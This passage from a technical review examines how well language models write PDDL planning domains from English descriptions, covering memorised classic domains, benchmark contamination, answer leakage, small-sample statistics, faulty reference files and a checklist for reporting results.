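A third possible cause is that the model writes the domain it remembers instead of the one described. In the Tower of Hanoi problems used with *PDDLCoder*, the text requires every move to end on a peg. Several of the weaker models wrote domains that broke this requirement and could not correct them within 50 steps. They may have been reproducing the best-known PDDL version of the puzzle, which lets a disc move onto another disc. The text states the requirement, so omission cannot be the cause.

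Disguising the names is one way to test for this. Huang and Zhang compared ordinary block stacking with a version that replaces all the names with nonsense words, using heavily templated descriptions for both. The table shows how many plans out of 100 were correct.

| Model | Ordinary names | Nonsense names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80 | 98 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 70 |
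| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59 | 5 |

Gemma 2 9B improved from 10 to 99 when nonsense names replaced the familiar words. The text gave every precondition and effect, so the model only had to copy them, and what it had learned about blocks apparently interfered. But three of the six models did worse with nonsense names, so familiar words helped those models more than they misled them. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so small differences in scores are meaningless.

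Another test is to change the task itself. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one sentence to standard problems, for example that no stack may ever be more than one block high. A model that relied on the remembered domain would ignore the sentence. Accuracy often fell by half, and by around 30% for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested. However, models that planned directly also did worse, and models that wrote formal files made more syntax errors. When nonsense words replaced the names, the added sentence reduced the accuracy of models that wrote PDDL by two thirds or more. If a remembered domain were the main problem, disguising it should have made the added sentence less harmful.

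Missing or wrong predicates were among the most common mistakes, which suggests a different difficulty. Many constraints need a predicate that the standard domain lacks, such as one that records the height of a stack. Huang, Mohan and colleagues also checked 20 samples for plans that were correct only by luck, found none, and concluded that such cases are negligible. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, because if one plan in ten were correct by luck, a sample of 20 would still contain no such plan about 12% of the time.

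Familiarity with a domain may cause some errors, but models also write unfaithful domains without it. The clearest evidence is that most of the domains they wrote for the 24 new tasks were unfaithful, even though they had no earlier version to remember. Familiarity can even help, since skeleton descriptions worked as well as base ones only because names such as "light-fire" and "pick-up-package" call up the right associations.

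### Constructs that models seldom use unprompted

Some tasks are awkward to describe with basic actions. Copy 4 of the ball domain is wrong because "pick" leaves the ball's old location true. Deleting the location is one remedy. Another is to let "at" mean that the ball is in the room, whether or not the robot is holding it, and to have "move" update the location of any ball in the hand:

```
(:action move
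  :parameters (?from ?to - room)
  :precondition (at-robot ?from)
  :effect (and (at-robot ?to) (not (at-robot ?from))
               (forall (?b - ball)
                 (when (carry ?b)
                   (and (at ?b ?to) (not (at ?b ?from)))))))
```

With this action, Copy 4 is faithful to the new meaning of "at". The two-ball task then takes six actions, because a ball counts as being in the right-hand room as soon as the robot carries it in. If the list of predicates defines "at" this way but the model writes the simple "move", the planner's state still has the ball in the old room after the robot has carried it out. The file remains valid, and nothing in it indicates that a conditional effect is missing.

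Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues found that even Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, could write fairly coherent conditional effects, but only the strongest models could use error messages to produce files that parsed. They conclude that users need to ask for such features explicitly in the prompt, by listing them in the :requirements line or by using phrases like "for all". They did not compare prompts with and without these hints, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

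The ring task suggests that allowing an agent to use conditional effects is not enough to ensure that it does. Picking up a ring has to uncover the ring below it, if there is one, and a conditional effect expresses that directly. Separate actions for the two cases would also work, but the task allows only the three actions in the description. The prompt for *PDDLCoder* lists conditional effects among the features the agent may use, but in the published run the agent used none and ruled out the impossible plan by forbidding stacks.

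## How far the benchmarks can be trusted

The ring-and-peg task is unusual among these experiments because its creators had not published the domain before they tested it. Most reported scores come from domains that have been public for years. The scores also depend on what the prompt revealed, the number of domains and runs, who checked the reference files and which models the researchers tested.

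### Domains the models may have seen

Blocksworld, Gripper, Logistics and other competition domains are widely available online, often with solved problems. A model that has learned one of these domains can write it from memory instead of deriving it from the description. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues report that chatbots now often reproduce all of Blocksworld or Gripper without explicit prompting. In a contamination test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 often reproduced parts of domains from earlier studies but seldom parts of those in *Text2World*. *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) cites this test as evidence that leading models have memorized PDDL.

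*Text2World* has been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on its files and descriptions. GPT-4's low rate is therefore weak evidence about those models.

The 2026 experiments by Oswald and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a domain's familiarity might matter. Two of their eight domains are classics (block stacking and an elevator), three are obscure (hiking and two Pac-Man domains), and the researchers designed the other three. The table shows heuristic domain equivalence (HDE) without feedback, averaged from their results for single domains.

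| Model | Classic domains | Obscure domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat model | 62% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5-nano | 61% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76% | 53% | 41% |

All three models did worst on the new domains. Memorization is one explanation, but the new domains may also be harder, and three domains are a small sample. A study that used only the two classic domains would have reported 76% for GPT-5-mini, nearly twice its score on the new ones.

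Researchers have four main remedies, and each has limits.

Katz and colleagues recommend generating random problems, and generators exist for more than 60 domains. This works well when a model plans, but it does not help when the model writes the domain file, because every new problem about moving balls needs the same "move", "pick" and "drop" actions.

Planning researchers have long replaced the names in domains with random words, calling the results mystery domains. Katz and colleagues doubt that these test language models reliably, because meaningless or misleading names can impair a model's performance. When the task is to write a domain, renaming also removes clues the model may need. If "pick" becomes "grell" and "ball" becomes "tove", the model can't infer that a full hand can't pick up another ball unless the description says so. Renaming also leaves the structure intact, and in half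 of the domains that Corrêa and colleagues used, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized the puzzle behind the random names.

Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues required each of their 24 new domains to work differently from existing ones, so renaming an old one was not enough. They still allowed common names such as "pick-up" and "handempty", so parts of a new domain can look familiar. The more complex domains took people many rounds of revision, which limits how many a group can write, and a domain is no longer new once it is public.

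**Private references.** To delay this, the same researchers plan to publish only the English descriptions. Others would submit generated domains to a server and get back scores, but the server was not yet running when they described it. They also plan to add domains regularly and to watermark the files so they can detect whether a new model has trained on them. However, anyone can write PDDL from the public descriptions and post it online, and repeated submissions would show which changes raise the score. Outsiders also can't check a private reference for mistakes.

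Keeping domains out of a benchmark's training set is a weaker protection. NL-pddlgym holds out its four test domains so that nobody tunes a method on them, but the Tower of Hanoi, elevator and satellite domains are classics that the language models may already have learned.

### Answers in the input

A prompt can also contain part of the answer, because someone who writes a description with the PDDL file open tends to mention exactly what the file contains. For most NL-pddlgym problems, DeepSeek v4 Flash wrote the English text from the reference problem file, with instructions to preserve the objects, the initial state and the goal. One text lists the position of each ring by name, whereas a person might only have said that the rings were mixed up. DeepSeek v4 Flash was also one of the six models tested, and it may have had an advantage over the other five on prompts it had written.

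One remedy is to have people write the text without seeing the PDDL. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), employees of a company wrote 90 goals for eight domains. More than half of the goals came from people who had never modelled in PDDL and could not see the domain files. PDDL cannot express 45 of the goals, so the test can show whether a model invents a translation when none exists. For example, a basic PDDL goal describes only the final state, so it can't require that the robot never leave ball 1 alone in a room. The same approach would work for descriptions of whole domains, but these take much longer to write.

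A list of predicates also gives the model part of the answer. Researchers supply the list so that they can compare the model's domain with the reference, but the list also keeps the model from leaving out a needed predicate, a common fault in the failures that Huang and Zhang examined.

Feedback can leak information in the same way. Oswald and colleagues took their good plans and landmarks from the reference domain. They scored the domains on other problems, but the model writes one domain file for both sets, so a message such as "every plan must include moving back to the left" gives the model information about the correct file. The results are a fair estimate of what the method could do for a user who can supply correct landmarks, but not of what the model can do from a description alone. The agent in *PDDLCoder* gets no feedback from the test environment while it works.

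In studies that train a model, the test problems may repeat the training problems. Katz and colleagues warn that a random split does not prevent this, because a generator can produce two problems that differ only in the names of their objects. For example, a two-ball problem with "ball1" and "ball2" swapped is the same problem. They recommend splitting by the number of objects or the length of the plan, but this can also mislead. If the test problems have up to 20 blocks but no plan may exceed 10 steps, the robot can move at most five blocks, so the larger problems are barely harder than the smaller ones.

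### Few domains and single runs

PDDLCoder solved 95 of the 106 test problems in NL-pddlgym, with one attempt at each. If the problems were independent, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, would give the range of true success rates that fit this result:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 95/106, n = 106 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is 82% to 94%.

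The problems are not independent, however, because they come from only four domains. All 30 ring problems share one domain text, which omits the rule that only the top ring can move. A model that misses this rule in one problem is likely to miss it in others, even though PDDLCoder writes a new file each time. Testing thirty more ring problems would therefore give little evidence of how well the system would do on a fifth domain.

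A more cautious calculation treats each domain as one observation. The four success rates have a mean of 88% and a standard error of 4.5 points. With only four observations, the 95% range extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, which gives 74% to 100%. The same method can compare PDDLCoder with the other systems. The table shows results for the main model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, as percentages, with leads in percentage points.

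| | Elevator | Tower of Hanoi | Rings | Satellites | Mean | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder's success rate | 90 | 75 | 93 | 94 | 88 | 74 to 100 |
| Lead over NL2Plan | 20 | 35 | 60 | 50 | 41 | 13 to 69 |
| Lead over chain of thought | 0 | 15 | −3 | 39 | 13 | −18 to 43 |

PDDLCoder's lead over NL2Plan is large and appears in every domain, so it would probably hold in other domains like these. Its lead over direct planning comes mostly from the satellite problems, and the range for that lead includes zero. These ranges are valid only if the four domains are a random sample of the domains a user might want, which nobody has shown.

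Many other studies also have fewer independent observations than their totals suggest. Kagitha, Sun and colleagues used 100 problems per domain, but only three domains, all well known. Liu, Kong and colleagues have 300 results for each method, but these come from only 30 domain files. In *ALPSBench*, the best result was 5 equivalent domains out of 16. The Wilson interval for this is 14% to 56%, so the difference from the 4 out of 16 that the same model reached with another drafting method could be due to chance. The benchmark also uses only two problems to decide whether each domain passes.

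Single runs add more uncertainty. Oswald and colleagues ran each setting 20 times, and a typical standard error for one domain was about five points, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points (5 × √20) between single runs. Two equally good methods, each run once on one domain, could therefore easily differ by 30 points. Half of the 20 runs used a second version of the description, so some of this spread comes from the wording, which would also vary between users.

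Many researchers set the model's temperature to zero so that it always chooses the most probable token. *Text2World* and both benchmark studies by Tantakoun and colleagues did this to make their results reproducible. But this still gives only one answer per prompt, and a slightly different prompt might have led to a different file.

These problems also affect research on direct planning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared prompting strategies and agent designs on four models, with problems that take 2 to 30 actions to solve. The differences between strategies varied by model and were "statistically fragile". The most expensive strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times more without raising average success.

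### Mistakes in the reference, and correct answers that differ from it

Comparing a generated domain with a reference domain is reliable only if the reference is correct. Many of the *Text2World* domains had no problem files, so Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues question whether those domains produce correct plans. The automatic filters did not test for this. The two experts who reviewed the English descriptions agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82), but they checked whether the descriptions met the annotation rules, not whether the PDDL was correct.

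Suppose the file in the repository had been Copy 2 of the ball domain, in which "pick" needs no free hand. A model that wrote the original, correct domain would then get an F1 of 0.8 for the preconditions of "pick" and an HDE of 0.5 on the two shortest plans, while a model that repeated the mistake would get perfect scores.

Automatic translation causes other errors. Katz and colleagues give an example from an early version of AutoPlanBench, a benchmark in which a language model translates PDDL into English. The model translated the action "get-pop", which means getting a soda, as "get population of an object".

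The obvious remedy is to check the problems by hand. La Malfa and colleagues inspected a trip-planning benchmark because their system did badly on it but well on meeting schedules, and concluded that planning benchmarks are "ambiguous, if not wrong". *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reports that three people with graduate training in planning checked 90 generated problems from three domains and excluded none. Even with no faults found in 90 problems, the fault rate could still be about 3%.

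Even a correct reference shows only one way to model the task. The ball domain with "busy" instead of "free" is correct but scores badly on literals, and a version that forbids moves from a room to itself loses points on HDE. Testing plans in an environment avoids the first problem, and using human judges avoids both. *Generating Domain Models for Automated Planning from Natural Language Descriptions* (Acitelli, Marella and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment by experts and a language model of domains for 30 *Text2World* tasks, and reports that the domains were syntactically correct and semantically coherent. But coherence is a weaker standard than faithfulness, since a domain such as Copy 2 can be coherent without being faithful to the task.

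Another option is to test only what the description settles. The good and bad plans that Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher used could serve this purpose. A ball benchmark could include a bad plan in which the robot picks up a second ball with a full hand, and leave out every plan with a move from left to left. Any faithful domain would then pass, as long as it used the same action names and parameters.

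### The models that researchers tested

Most studies from 2026 use small or mid-sized models. The table lists the strongest models that had to write PDDL in seven of them.

| Study | What the models wrote | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues (*ALPSBench*) | domains | GPT-5-mini, o4-mini |
| Oswald and colleagues | domains | GPT-5-mini |
| Liu, Kong and colleagues | domains | GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-v4-flash |
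| *PDDLCoder* | both files | DeepSeek v4 Flash |
| Musumeci and colleagues | both files | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | both files | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Rosa and colleagues | problem files only | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 |

No published study appears to have tested the behavior of whole domains that the strongest models of late 2026 wrote from plain descriptions. The closest result is from Rosa and colleagues, who found that the stronger models they tested nearly always succeeded on classical problem files. But these models received a correct domain, and the Planetarium part of the test uses well-known domains. Rosa and colleagues based their main results on GPT-4.1-mini because they also wanted to know how cheaper models perform.

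Low scores from older or smaller models are poor evidence of what is possible now. On Planetarium's problem files, the strongest models went from mostly wrong in 2024 to nearly always right in 2026. Writing a domain is harder, so models may not have improved as much at that.

A model's settings also affect its score. In their comparison of drafting methods, Tantakoun and colleagues turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning because it used up the token budget before the model finished. In the tests of *PDDLCoder*, Qwen 3.6 and gpt-oss-120b often ignored the required response format, so the system received no PDDL. Such failures show that a model was incompatible with the surrounding software, not that it misunderstood the task.

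### The call for more rigorous research

Katz and colleagues argue that research on planning with language models repeats mistakes that planning researchers have already made and corrected. They first posted their paper in May 2025, and a version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* had raised some of these concerns earlier. It questioned the assumptions that a sample of problems and domains is fair to every planner, and that small differences in notation don't affect the results.

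Their main recommendations are to define the planning problem clearly, to use checks that others can repeat independently, to compare against strong and relevant methods, and to test on varied domains with increasing difficulty and controls for novelty. They also answer three objections:

- **Planning with language models is a different kind of problem, with vague goals and incomplete information.** They reply that researchers should then identify a well-defined version of the task, so that others can check whether an answer is correct. This is difficult for domain writing, because filling gaps in a vague description is part of the task.
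- **Only success matters, and a validator can filter out bad answers.** They reply that if correct answers are very rare, the system may need an enormous number of attempts. For a generated domain, the objection fails for a simpler reason, because a plan validator can't tell whether the domain itself is correct.
- **Models have seen everything, so researchers should simply use harder tests.** They agree that tests must withstand memorization, but warn that harder benchmarks often replace exact checks with a language model's opinion, or combine so many skills that a low score explains nothing. NL-pddlgym partly avoids this with its four levels of outcome.

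Some of the best responses come from the group's own members. Muise co-wrote *ALPSBench*, which has new domains and planned private references, and Katz, Kokel and Sohrabi co-wrote the study that ran each setting 20 times. Outside the group, La Malfa and colleagues say their experience with faulty benchmarks supports the call. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* introduces a benchmark with thirteen domains whose problems have increasing numbers of objects, though its results still depend on whether a planner finds a plan.

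Even these studies don't follow all the advice. Katz and colleagues criticize using the search method A* with estimates that can exceed the number of steps left to the goal, since A* may then miss the shortest plan. *ALPSBench* does this for its hard domains, so the single plan it tests there may not be the shortest, which can affect whether a fault shows up. Katz and colleagues also warn against introducing a new method and a new benchmark in the same paper, as *PDDLCoder* and *ALPSBench* both do, because the benchmark may favour the method.

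### What a paper should report

The slides by Katz and colleagues include a six-point checklist for planning with language models in general. The list below adapts and extends it for papers about generated domains.

1. Where each domain comes from and when it became public, with separate results for well-known and new domains.
2. Everything the model received, including predicates, action names, parameters and worked examples, and whether the people or models that wrote the descriptions had seen the PDDL.
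3. What the feedback was based on, and whether a user without a reference domain could provide it.
4. How the researchers checked the references, at least by solving problems with them, and which points the descriptions leave open.
5. The number of files that parse, that yield a plan, and that yield a plan that works in the reference domain or an independent environment. For HDE, the two shares should appear separately.
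6. The exact version of each measure, including the syntax checker, the planner's settings, and the number of problems and plans. Even text similarity varies between studies. *ALPSBench* divides the number of edits by the combined length of the two files, so two equally long files with nothing in common would still score 50%.
7. The number of domains, problems and runs, the result for each domain, and a margin of error that treats problems from the same domain as related.
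8. The exact models, their reasoning settings and token limits, and how many failures came from cut-off or badly formatted answers.
9. The cost of each method in tokens, model calls, retries and time, with the same limits for all methods where possible.
10. The generated files themselves, so that others can score them again when someone finds a mistake in a reference or a better measure.
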